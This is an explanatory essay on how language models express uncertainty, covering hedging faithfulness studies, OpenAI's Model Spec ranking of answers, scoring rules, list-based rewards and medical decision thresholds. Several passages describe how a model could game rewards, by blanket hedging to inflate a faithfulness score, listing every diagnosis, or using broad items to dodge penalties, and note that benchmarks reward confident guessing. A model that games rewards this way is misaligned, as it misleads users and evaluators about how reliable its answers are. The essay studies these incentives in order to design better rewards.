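To find out whether a hedge is honest, a researcher needs some measure of how confident the model is. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed asking the model the same question repeatedly. If it keeps giving the same answer, it is confident, and if it gives conflicting answers, it isn't. They call a response faithful when its wording matches this internal confidence:

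$$\text{faithfulness}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{dec}(A_i)-\text{conf}(A_i)\right|$$

The response contains $n$ assertions, $A_1$ to $A_n$. The confidence $\text{conf}(A_i)$ is the share of 20 repeated answers that don't contradict the assertion. The decisiveness $\text{dec}(A_i)$ is the probability that a reader would assign to the assertion from its wording alone, as estimated by another language model.

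Suppose a model diagnoses muscle strain in 11 of 20 attempts and gives an incompatible diagnosis in the other nine, so its confidence in muscle strain is 0.55. "This is definitely muscle strain" has a decisiveness of 1 and therefore a faithfulness of 0.55, while "Muscle strain is slightly more likely than not" has a decisiveness of about 0.55 and a faithfulness close to 1. The measure also penalises hedging on an answer the model gives every time.

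The 2024 study tested models from the GPT and Gemini families on factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, even when their repeated answers conflicted. Prompts that asked for hedging produced some, but often in the wrong places. To compare models fairly, the study averaged faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. The best result was 0.70.

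That average has its own weakness, because it can reward blanket hedging. By the formula, a model that worded every answer as an even bet would score 0.75, higher than every model in the study, because the average distance between 0.5 and a number spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.25. The researchers also plotted decisiveness against confidence, which would reveal such a model, and found only a weak relationship in two of their best results. A high faithfulness score is good evidence of honest hedging only if the wording also varies with the confidence.

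*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the basic finding on a larger scale. The 16 models it tested on ten sets of questions largely failed to match their words to their confidence. Prompts that told the models to reflect on their own certainty improved this faithfulness by up to 61%, but methods designed to make confidence match accuracy sometimes reduced it.

Faithfulness to a model's own confidence can conflict with calibration, which matches stated confidence to accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20 is confident, so a faithful answer would carry no hedge, although a calibrated one would. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can remove. They argue that faithfulness is more achievable because a model can in principle detect its own confidence without knowing the truth. But even when a model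 represents its confidence faithfully, the reader still needs to know how often answers given with that confidence are right.

A model's hedges might also be consistent in a way that human readers miss. For example, a model might always use "perhaps" when it is 80% confident, and a reader who knew this could interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences where it appeared.

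Within a set of questions, the average confidence for each hedge typically varied by only 8% to 29% of the mean, depending on the model, although confidence in individual answers ranged from about 0 to 1. Much of the apparent stability in the order of the hedges across question sets came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. Without it, the rank correlation for one large model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader could therefore learn something from whether that model hedged, but little from which hedge it chose.

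Telling models to hedge when they are unsure can help. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared answers given with and without that instruction. With it, the AUROC of GPT-5-mini's wording, which measures how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on one set of questions about obscure facts and from 0.76 to 0.81 on another. Some of this separation comes from refusals to answer, which the researchers counted as zero confidence. The results are more encouraging than those of 2024, but the researchers tested newer models and compared the wording with the truth instead of with the model's own confidence.

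Training can also directly reward a model for expressing its uncertainty faithfully. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a confidence number after each sentence and earns reward when the number matches how consistent its repeated answers are. Other rewards protect accuracy and ordinary calibration. The model also predicts how faithful its numbers are, and training gives extra weight to the more faithful answers whose predictions were accurate. This extra step improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning.

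Another model turns the numbers into words only afterwards. The researchers kept this step separate because models trained with reinforcement learning tend to settle on a few stock phrases, and measures of faithfulness don't penalise repetition. The design suggests that a reward can teach honest uncertainty if it checks each statement of confidence against something other than its wording.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, instead repair answers after a model has written them. They estimate how confident an answer sounds, correct that estimate using a record of right and wrong answers, and have a model rewrite the answer with hedges of the corrected strength. This improved calibration by up to 58%. This kind of correction would turn Carla's forecasts into Ben's. But if the original wording made a guess and a well-known fact sound equally certain,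 a correction based on the wording alone would give both equally strong hedges.

### Hedging on wrong answers

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied the hedges that models produce without being asked. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a crucial detail. One question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and its incomplete version was "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers registered their predictions before scoring any answers.

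When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Their wording gave little sign that they were guessing. They hedged in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it.

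Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but the difference was too small to be of much use (AUROC 0.56).

The published error rates were about 44% for all answers, 64% for hedged answers and 40% for the rest. A reader who noticed a hedge would have good reason to check the answer, but one who saw no hedge would learn little. If the reader used 64% and 40% as forecasts of error, the forecasts would have a resolution of about 0.008, out of an uncertainty of 0.247. The hedges would therefore remove about 3% of the uncertainty, compared with 73% for Ben's estimates.

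The 75.3% figure needs careful interpretation. The researchers counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements, so some answers counted as unhedged did express doubt. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The two raters at first agreed only moderately on this category, then agreed fully after rereading the definitions and scoring it again. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and they tested no proprietary models.

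The study also doesn't show that the models hid doubts they had. The researchers planned to repeat questions to see whether the answers changed, but didn't run that test. Some of the unhedged errors may have been honest mistakes by a model that would have given the same answer every time.

### Why rewarding hedges doesn't work

These models hedged too little, since they gave no warning with most of their errors, and their hedges were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. A developer who saw only the missing warnings might add a rubric criterion such as "acknowledges uncertainty". A model could most easily satisfy this by hedging every answer. In Sadi and colleagues' data, that would add a warning to about 390 wrong answers, but also to about 580 right ones. The warning's resolution would fall from 0.008 to zero because every answer would carry the same one.

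Punishing hedges also leaves readers unable to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. A rule that forbids hedges, or a grader that marks down uncertain wording, would remove about 70 needless hedges from right answers and about 130 useful ones from wrong answers. Readers would again have only the average error rate of 44% to apply to every answer.

A more careful criterion might reward hedges only where the model is likely to be wrong, but a model can also meet that with a crude habit. Yona, Geva and Matias warn that training may teach a model to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, regardless of its confidence. The model's hedges would then match its errors better on average, since models make more mistakes about obscure things, but it would still attach a needless warning to every obscure fact it knows well.

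A grader that reads one answer at a time can't easily notice any of this. If a patient's symptoms did suggest a 30% risk, Ben and Anna would both write "30%". Someone who saw only that patient's file could check whether the symptoms supported the number, but would need other patients' files to discover that Anna gives it to everyone.

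## When to commit to an answer

A doctor with perfectly calibrated probabilities still has to decide what to tell a patient with chest pain. If she believes there is a 55% chance of muscle strain, she could answer "muscle strain", "muscle strain or pleurisy", a list of all fourteen possible conditions, or "I don't know". All of these are consistent with her belief, so calibration alone doesn't determine which one to give. Committing means naming one answer, or a short ranked list, as the best supported. The risk is that a narrower answer is more likely to be wrong.

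### Being right and being informative

A good answer must be informative as well as true, because the least informative answer is always the most likely to be true. *Guessing as Compression* gives the example of someone who sees a small bird. "A sparrow or an ostrich" is at least as probable as "a sparrow", but it would be an absurd guess. In 1995, the psychologists Yaniv and Foster treated the problem as a choice of grain, meaning how precise an answer should be. Someone unsure of a date can give a year, a decade or a century, and each step makes the answer more likely to be right but less useful.

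Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, express the trade-off as a formula. Their main example is Latif, who must choose between four law schools. Going by past applicants, he has a 38% chance of picking Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses. "Not Yale" is a strange guess, although it has a 62% chance of being true. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also strange, even though its probability is 70% and that of "Yale or Harvard" is 68%.

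Two rules account for most of these judgements. A guess that includes one possibility must also include every likelier one, a rule called Filtering. A guess must also leave out anything that doesn't bear on the question, so "Yale, and it's cold in London today" fails. Within those limits the guesser may name one school, two, three or all four, depending on how much they value being specific:

$$E(g)=P(g)\cdot J^{\,Q_g}$$

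Here $P(g)$ is the probability that guess $g$ is true, and $Q_g$ is the share of possible answers it rules out. The number $J$, which is at least 1, represents how much the guesser values being specific. A false guess is worth nothing. When $J$ is 1, only truth counts, and "one of those four" is the best guess. In Latif's case, "Yale or Harvard" is best when $J$ is between 2.80 and 10.25, and "Yale" is best above that.

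The patient has fourteen possible diagnoses. "Strain" rules out thirteen of them and has a 55% chance of being true, while "strain or pleurisy" rules out twelve and has a 75% chance. The longer answer is better when

$$J<\left(\frac{0.75}{0.55}\right)^{14}\approx 77$$

With $J$ at 10, "strain" is worth 4.67, "strain or pleurisy" is worth 5.40, and the list that adds pneumonia is worth 5.31. Answer A's four conditions are best when $J$ is between about 1.35 and 2.5. Answer B's fourteen are best only when $J$ is below 1.08, where the patient gains almost nothing from a narrower answer.

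The formula doesn't account for order, so "pleurisy or strain" scores the same as "strain or pleurisy". A ranked list can be better than its score suggests. Answer A puts strain first and calls it the most likely, so it commits to a diagnosis while still warning the patient about the alternatives.

The philosopher Isaac Levi had proposed an earlier version of the trade-off in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). As Dorst and Mandelkern present it, Levi's formula subtracts a charge for every possibility that a guess leaves open:

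$$P(g)-\frac{q\,k}{n}$$

The guess leaves open $k$ of the $n$ possible answers, and $q$ is the guesser's boldness, from 0 to 1. Each diagnosis on the patient's list therefore carries a penalty of $q/14$, or about 7% at most. Strain, pleurisy and pneumonia are each more likely than that, so even the boldest guesser would name all three.

Dorst and Mandelkern object that Levi's formula ranks poor guesses in the wrong order. A contradiction such as "He'll go to Yale and he won't" leaves nothing open, so it scores 0. Answering "yes" to "Will Latif go to Yale?" scores $0.38-q/2$, which is lower than the contradiction's score when $q$ is above 0.76. Someone who wants only the best guess can ignore this, but it matters in reinforcement learning, which often involves favouring the least bad of several bad answers.

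### Where the formulas disagree

Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, accepts the trade-off but objects to how Dorst and Mandelkern measure it. One objection concerns cases with no evidence to go on. On their formula, a guesser with $J$ at 4 is indifferent between "heads" and "heads or tails" for a fair coin, but for a fair die should name any four of the six numbers. Skipper thinks a neutral attitude should be possible, on which all these guesses are equally good.

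The same thing happens with the earlier patient whose fever had fourteen equally likely causes. With $J$ at 10, the doctor should name six of them according to the formula. But nothing in the evidence favours any six over the other eight, so a doctor who named six would wrongly suggest that those were more likely.

Skipper's other objection is that, on Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, the best guess depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities it leaves out. Suppose Woods has a 98% chance of winning a golf tournament, Mickelson has 1%, and everyone else shares the last 1%. "Woods" is a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson" for anyone who cares at all about being specific. But if the last 1% is split among enough players, the formula ranks "Woods or Mickelson" higher, however large $J$ is.

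In the chest-pain case, a doctor could group the nine rare conditions as "something else", leaving six possible answers instead of fourteen. With $J$ at 10, the best guess would change from "strain or pleurisy" to "strain", though nothing about the patient had changed. This dependence on how conditions are grouped is a serious weakness in a rule for language models, which can easily list more rare conditions.

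Skipper considers a defence of the original formula. The two favourites stand out more when a hundred players share the remaining chance, so perhaps naming both makes more sense. To test this, Skipper imagines that the third-best golfer withdraws and a hundred amateurs take over his 10% chance. Under the formula, a spectator who had said "Woods" would now have to say "Woods or Mickelson", which seems odd when neither man's chances have changed. I think the same change would be unreasonable in a diagnosis.

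The replacement formula measures specificity by the logarithm of $n/k$, where $k$ is again the number of possibilities left open. The choice between two guesses then depends only on their probabilities and lengths, so splitting up the unnamed conditions no longer affects it. The table gives the best answer for the patient under each formula. The two $J$ scales differ, so only the order of the rows can be compared.

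| Best answer | $J$ for Dorst and Mandelkern | $J$ for Skipper |
|---|---|---|
| Strain | above 77 | above 1.56 |
| Strain or pleurisy | 8.0 to 77 | 1.44 to 1.56 |
| Adding pneumonia | 2.5 to 8.0 | 1.26 to 1.44 |
| Adding pulmonary embolism | 1.35 to 2.5 | 1.10 to 1.26 |
| Adding heart attack | 1.09 to 1.35 | 1.05 to 1.10 |
| All fourteen | below 1.08 | below 1.05 |

On Skipper's scale, the neutral value of $J$ is about 2.72. At that value, a guess's score is the average probability of its items, so the single most likely answer scores highest unless there is a tie. Any longer list reflects extra caution. Under the new formula, the best list also doesn't include one possibility and leave out another that is almost equally likely. In a race where three horses have chances of 50%, 26% and 24%, no value of $J$ makes it best to name exactly two. For the patient, a list of six to thirteen conditions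 is never best, because it would include some of the nine equally unlikely ones and omit others.

*Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) gives an account that doesn't assign values to guesses. The accounts disagree mostly about where a list of possibilities should stop. Levi, Dorst and Mandelkern, and Skipper all add possibilities in order of probability and need some outside judgement of how much a specific answer is worth to the person asking.

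Another difficulty is that the likeliest answer may still be probably wrong. The best guess about where Latif will go is "Yale", but the best guess about whether he will go to Yale is "no". *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that this conflicts with the natural demand that a person's guesses fit together. The same conflict could arise for a patient whose likeliest diagnosis, a strain, had a 38% chance. The doctor might answer "What do I have?" with "a strain" and "So it's a strain?" with "probably not". Saying "A strain is the likeliest single cause, but it's more likely to be something else" would answer both questions honestly.

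### When to hedge and when to say nothing

None of these formulas for guessing accounts for how much harm a wrong answer could do, or for the option of not answering. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, addresses this by ranking five outcomes. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version from May 2024, quotes the order from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

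The ranking has no numbers, but adding some shows how it could guide a choice. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5 and −1, and the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right.

| Response | Value if right | Value if wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 1 | −1 | $2p-1$ |
| Hedged answer | 0.7 | −0.5 | $1.2p-0.5$ |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A confident answer is best when $p$ is above 62.5%, a hedged one is best between about 42% and 62.5%, and no answer is best below about 42%. At 55%, "It's probably a muscle strain" is worth 0.16 and "It's a muscle strain" is worth 0.10, so the doctor should hedge.

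Under these values, a model also scores higher if it varies its hedging with the evidence. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 50% chance on the rest. It would average 0.34 by hedging every answer, 0.40 by hedging none, and 0.45 by hedging only the answers with a 50% chance of being right.

Ranking the outcomes in this order doesn't guarantee that hedging is ever the best choice. If a hedged right answer scored 0.4 and a hedged wrong one −0.9, the order would be the same, but the model should answer confidently when its chance of being right is above 50% and say nothing when it is below. Larger penalties for errors also change the thresholds. If a confident error scored −4 and a hedged error −2, with the other values as in the table, silence would be best up to about 74%, a hedged answer between about 74% and 87%, and a confident answer above that.

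The ranking also depends on what counts as a right answer. If a grader treated Answer B's list of fourteen diagnoses as a hedged right answer because it included the correct one, B would score 0.7 every time, far more than the 0.16 for "probably a muscle strain". To discourage such lists, the grader would have to judge the answer the model presents as most likely, or deduct points for the others.

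In a later version of the Spec, OpenAI kept the ranking and added advice on when to hedge. As a rule of thumb, the model should express uncertainty when it would, or should, change what the user does. The case for a warning is stronger when the doubt is greater or the consequences are more serious. OpenAI also distinguishes sources of doubt, including gaps in the model's knowledge, out-of-date information, unclear requests and events that nobody can predict.

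OpenAI's examples about MD5 hashes, which are codes that a computer calculates from a piece of text, illustrate the whole ranking. For the word "hello", whose hash is widely published, OpenAI approves of stating the correct hash plainly and marks adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor flaw. For a word whose hash the model hasn't memorised, OpenAI approves of admitting uncertainty and recommending a tool. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe" is a violation, and giving it without a qualification is worse.

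Another example deals with empty hedging. A user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer reports the suggested reasons and notes that neither company has confirmed them. An answer that says only that the reason is hard to know and "all just speculation" is a violation, because it doesn't tell the user what is known.

The examples don't always follow the ranking. For a difficult mathematics problem, OpenAI rates a hedged wrong answer above no answer. It treats "This question is too hard for me" as a violation, but finds only minor issues with a wrong solution that identifies the assumption most likely to be at fault. Effort seems to explain the difference, since admitting failure after several real attempts is also only a minor issue.

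According to the commentary on the first version, "too hard for me" was a reasonable reply to that problem. Its larger criticism was that a model shouldn't say "I don't know" when it knows more than the user and could give an estimate. Another question was why the recommended hedges were phrases such as "I think" instead of probabilities. Under the later version, models should still avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. Avoiding them makes conversation more natural, but readers interpret verbal hedges so differently that a patient may not be able to tell whether one means 55% or 75%.

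According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The Spec describes intended behaviour, which models may not yet show. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques.

### Tests that punish "I don't know"

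Many tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students facing hard exam questions. They argue that models keep stating plausible falsehoods partly because developers optimise them to do well on such tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, a set of science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks.

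Kalai and colleagues want the organisers of existing tests to change their scoring, because adding a few new tests for false statements would leave the old incentive in place. A penalty for errors is one way to do it. If a wrong answer costs $m$ points and silence costs nothing, answering pays only when

$$p>\frac{m}{1+m}$$

A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

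Neither right-or-wrong tests nor checklists penalize wrong guesses, which causes two seemingly opposite problems. A test that accepts only one answer encourages a model to commit when it should hesitate, while a checklist that accepts any number encourages it to list everything.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence and subtracts a Brier score from its reward instead of a fixed penalty. A model that states confidence $q$ earns $1-(1-q)^2$ if it is right and loses $q^2$ if it is wrong. At full confidence, the rewards are 1 and −1, the same as for a confident answer in the table above. At a confidence of 0.5, they are 0.75 and −0.25, and at zero confidence both are 0, the same as for silence. The reward therefore follows OpenAI's order but lets the model hedge by degrees.

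The best policy is to name the most likely answer and state its true probability. If "strain" has a 0.55 probability of being correct, stating it with 0.55 confidence scores about 0.30 on average, while full confidence scores 0.10. An honest answer with probability $p$ scores $p^2$, which is never negative, so answering is never worse than staying silent. The model can give even a very doubtful answer, as long as its stated confidence is low enough to warn the user.

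The user can then decide how much confidence to require. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) point out in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* that the right threshold varies. A programmer whose tests will catch mistakes can accept doubtful code, but a blind person relying on a description of a photograph may not be able to check it. Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that training on one answer at a time pushes confidence toward 0 or 1, which makes it hard to pick out the most reliable answers.

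The method sorts answers to many questions by stated confidence and finds the lowest cut-off that keeps the error rate among accepted answers within a chosen limit. Training rewards right answers above the cut-off and wrong answers below it. It repeats this for several error limits so the same confidence scores can serve both cautious and less cautious users.

With the earlier reward, a user could accept only 0.8% of answers to mathematics questions while keeping errors to 5%. The new method raised that share to 42.4%, with the same overall accuracy of 73.1%. When the mathematics-trained models answered general knowledge and reasoning questions, the share rose from 4.9% to 15.9%, so users could better tell which answers to trust, but accuracy fell slightly, from 56.6% to 53.6%.

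### Rewarding a list

Medical questions often call for several answers, each with its own probability. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends the confidence reward to such lists. The model names $K$ different answers, $a_1$ to $a_K$, with confidences $q_1$ to $q_K$, and earns

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}c_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if answer $a_i$ is correct and 0 if not. A simpler version omits the second term and just counts correct answers. The main experiments fixed $K$ at 3, so the model always had to give exactly three answers.

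The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of patient descriptions with reference lists of plausible diagnoses. They compared its sets of three diagnoses with three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. With the simpler reward, the average number of correct diagnoses per set rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but the accuracy of the first answer fell from 0.50 to 0.42. With the confidence term, the number correct rose from 0.65 to 0.77, and first-answer accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.43.

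First-answer accuracy may have fallen because producing a list makes it harder for the model to put its best diagnosis first, rather than because of the list reward. When the researchers asked the model trained on single answers with the simpler reward to give three, its first answer was also right only 42% of the time. The same request lowered accuracy to 32% for the model trained with confidences, so training on lists recovered some of the loss.

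The confidence term made the lists more informative. On the medical cases, the average gap between the first answer's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.01, compared with 0.16 for list training without that term. Results were worse on trivia questions after the researchers removed some of the necessary information. The model tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 1, though the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time. An honest list should leave some probability for answers that aren't on it. For the chest-pain patient, the three most likely conditions add up to 87%, leaving 13% for something else.

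Fixing $K$ matters because the model could otherwise raise its reward by listing conditions endlessly. The researchers don't discuss this case, but it follows from their formula. Suppose the model could add one more condition with probability $p$ of being correct and honestly stated its confidence as $p$. The expected number of correct answers would rise by $p$, while the average squared error would rise by at most $p(1-p)/(K+1)$, which is less than $p$. Adding any condition with a probability above zero would therefore increase the expected reward.

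With honest confidences, an answer naming only strain would score 0.30 on average, one naming Answer A's four conditions would score 0.79, and one naming all fourteen would score 0.95. Adding up the squared errors instead of averaging them wouldn't help, since each extra condition would still add $p^2$ to the expected score. Calibration stops the model from overstating an unlikely diagnosis but gives it no reason to leave one out.

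Levi's penalty for each open possibility provides that reason. Suppose a list scores one point if it contains the correct answer, minus a penalty $c$ for every item. An item with probability $p$ then adds $p-c$ on average, so it is worth including only if $p$ is greater than $c$. With a penalty of 0.05, the patient's list would contain strain, pleurisy, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, the same four as in Answer A. That list would score 0.73 on average, compared with 0.50 for strain alone and 0.30 for all fourteen.

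The penalty for each extra item should reflect the attention it takes and the worry or unnecessary tests it causes. At a penalty of 0.15, only strain and pleurisy would remain on the list, and at 0.01, heart attack would join them. The penalty also has to suit the rest of the reward. If the reward also subtracted the full squared error for each item, an item would need a probability above $\sqrt{c}$, or about 22% at a penalty of 0.05, and only strain would qualify.

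A model could try to avoid the penalty by using broader items. "A problem with the chest wall or lungs" covers all four of Answer A's conditions, so it would score 0.88 if the grader accepted it as one correct item. The medical experiments prevented this by requiring an exact match with the name of a diagnosis. A language model grader might be more lenient, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders sometimes accept the right general subject in place of a specific claim. Penalizing every condition that a phrase covers would remove the advantage.

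Dividing conditions too finely causes the reverse problem. If the model split pneumonia into three types with a 4% chance each, none would justify the 0.05 penalty for listing it, and pneumonia would disappear from the list even though it is twice as likely as pulmonary embolism. Someone has to decide which distinctions matter, perhaps by treating types of pneumonia as one item unless they need different treatment. Using the same penalty for every condition also leaves out heart attack, at 2%, although missing one could kill the patient.

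## Which possibilities belong in a differential diagnosis

Doctors include a condition in a differential diagnosis if it is a likely cause of the symptoms or if it would be dangerous to miss. A flat penalty per item is the same for a 2% chance of a heart attack as for a 2% chance of a bruised rib, which is why it kept heart attack off the chest-pain patient's list.

### Common causes and dangerous ones

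A doctor usually starts from how common each condition is among similar patients, then adjusts for how well it fits the findings. Suppose a clinic sees 240 people with chest pain, of whom 20 are having a heart attack and 10 have a pulmonary embolism. (These figures are invented too.) At this point heart attack is twice as likely as an embolism. The doctor then asks whether the pain gets worse on breathing in. A hundred patients say yes, including 2 of the 20 with a heart attack and 6 of the 10 with an embolism. For someone who says yes, the chances are now 2% and 6%, so one question has reversed the order:

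$$\frac{20}{10}\times\frac{2/20}{6/10}=\frac{1}{3}$$

The first fraction is the odds of heart attack against embolism before the question. The second is how often heart attack produces the finding, divided by how often embolism does. Each new finding changes the odds by the same rule, so a doctor's list should shrink or change order as the examination goes on.

A differential diagnosis should take into account severity and urgency as well as probability. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* points out that the most probable disease may make little difference to the patient's outcome, while missing a severe but less likely one could be disastrous. A stroke needs treatment at once, while many other conditions can wait without harm.

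The treatment can also matter. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious spot on the lung. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very probable. They want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy, which is highly toxic. A single probability cut-off would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

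### The threshold for acting

Two American physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, worked out where the cut-off should be. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has the disease. If they do, acting leaves them better off by $B$, the benefit. If they don't, acting leaves them worse off by $H$, the harm of unnecessary treatment. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit, $pB$, is larger than the expected harm, $(1-p)H$, which means when

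$$p>\frac{H}{H+B}$$

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) expresses this threshold as $1/(1+B/H)$, which shows more clearly that only the ratio of benefit to harm matters.

For a possible heart attack, the action might be an urgent hospital check. Suppose a needless check does the patient 1 unit of harm through lost time, worry and risk, and a timely one does 99 units of good for someone having a heart attack. The threshold is then 1%. Among 100 patients like ours, 2 would gain 99 units each and 98 would lose 1 unit each, for a net gain of 100 units. Heart attack therefore belongs on the list, and Answer A should have included it, although its advice on urgent care partly made up for the omission.

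Each of the nine remote conditions has a probability of about 0.56%. With the same benefit and harm, checking 100 patients for one of them would bring about 55 units of benefit and 99 of harm, so they stay off the list. A condition this unlikely would belong on the list only if checking for it helped a patient who had it more than 179 times as much as it harmed a patient who didn't.

Several unlikely conditions may also call for the same action. If three of the nine needed the same urgent check, their combined probability would be about 1.7%, enough to justify the check even though no single one of them would. The answer could then describe them as a group. Grouping by action also determines how finely to divide a disease such as pneumonia.

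This approach can include a less probable condition and leave out a more probable one. Suppose the patient also had a 4% chance of a bruised rib that would heal without treatment. Heart attack would be on the list at 2% and the bruise could be left off, which breaks the Filtering rule that Dorst and Mandelkern proposed for guesses. Their rule suits someone who wants to know what is true, but a patient also wants to know what to do.

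### Patients' values and the limits of the formula

People differ in how much they mind an unnecessary test, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for this to their version of the threshold. If our patient dreaded hospitals so much that a needless check counted as 3 units instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 2.9%, and a 2% chance of a heart attack would no longer justify going. A chatbot rarely knows how much its user minds a needless check, but it can still give the probability and the reason for the check so that the user can weigh them.

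The benefits and harms are hard to measure, and doctors haven't used the model widely, partly because the thresholds it gives often look implausibly far from the thresholds they act on. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that some of the mismatch comes from applying the model to the wrong problems. For example, a patient who has had one blood clot may take medicine to prevent another. The "disease" is then the event that treatment is meant to prevent, so the formula counts the same harm twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit.

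For such cases they assume the underlying condition is certain and divide the risk of harm from treatment by the share of events it prevents. They then compare the result with the risk of the event. If the medicine seriously harmed 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, it would be worth taking when the risk of another clot was above 2.5%, assuming the patient minded a clot and serious harm from the medicine equally.

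### Testing before treating

A condition can be too unlikely to treat and still be worth testing for. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease when a test is available. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and let the test result decide in between.

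Take pulmonary embolism, which doctors treat with drugs that can cause serious bleeding. Say that treatment is worth 90 units to someone with a clot and costs 10 units to someone without one, so with no test available the threshold is 10%. Now add a test that detects 90% of clots, gives a false alarm in 10% of people without one, and costs 0.1 units. Testing and then treating only the positives beats doing nothing when

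$$p>\frac{0.1\times10+0.1}{0.1\times10+0.9\times90}\approx1.3\%$$

A similar comparison puts the upper threshold at about 49%. At 6%, our patient shouldn't take the drugs yet but should have the test.

A condition belongs on the list, then, if it makes some action worthwhile, even if that action isn't treatment. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* extends the idea to family doctors deciding whether to refer a patient with suspected heart disease. For someone reading a chatbot's answer at home, the action may be calling an ambulance, booking an appointment or watching for a particular symptom.

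The harms can be equally varied. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* lists medical, financial, psychological and social harms, as well as lost opportunities. A list of fourteen frightening diagnoses can do a patient some harm before anyone orders a test.

### What an unlikely condition needs beside it

An honest list can therefore include more than the most likely causes, but each improbable one needs a reason for including it and an action to take. A better version of Answer A might add, "A heart attack is unlikely, about 2%, but delay could be fatal, so get checked today." Answer B also lists heart attack, but it doesn't explain to the patient why that matters more than the thirteen other causes.

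A model could learn to attach the same stock reason and action to every disease. "Dangerous if missed, so see a doctor" would fit hundreds of them. The reason for including a disease has to draw on this patient's findings, and the action has to be worth taking given how likely the disease is in this patient.

Models seem to be worse at choosing what to do than at noticing what is wrong. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten systems 365 laboratory reports from real patients and scored the answers on criteria written by physicians. On average, the systems earned 77% of the points for identifying relevant information but only 16% of the points for recommending next steps. The criteria followed mostly Chinese guidelines, so sound advice based on other countries' guidelines may have lost points.

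### Closing too early

The classic error in diagnosis is to settle on an explanation before checking the alternatives. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) tests models for this error with a simulated oral exam. A model received a brief description of a patient, asked questions, requested physical examinations and gave a provisional diagnosis. It then ordered tests and gave a final diagnosis.

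The researchers used a language model to sort the failures of the six models they tested. The largest group, 348 cases, involved unsuitable hypotheses. Another 291 involved settling on a diagnosis too early, and 90 involved inadequate tests. The models' confidence also tended to rise in any diagnosis they kept from the first stage to the second, whether or not it was right.

Removing diagnoses between the two stages was more consistently associated with better results than adding them was. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the six models, dropped about three diagnoses per case and added about two. The removals may not have caused the better results, since a model that had the right answer early only needed to discard the others.

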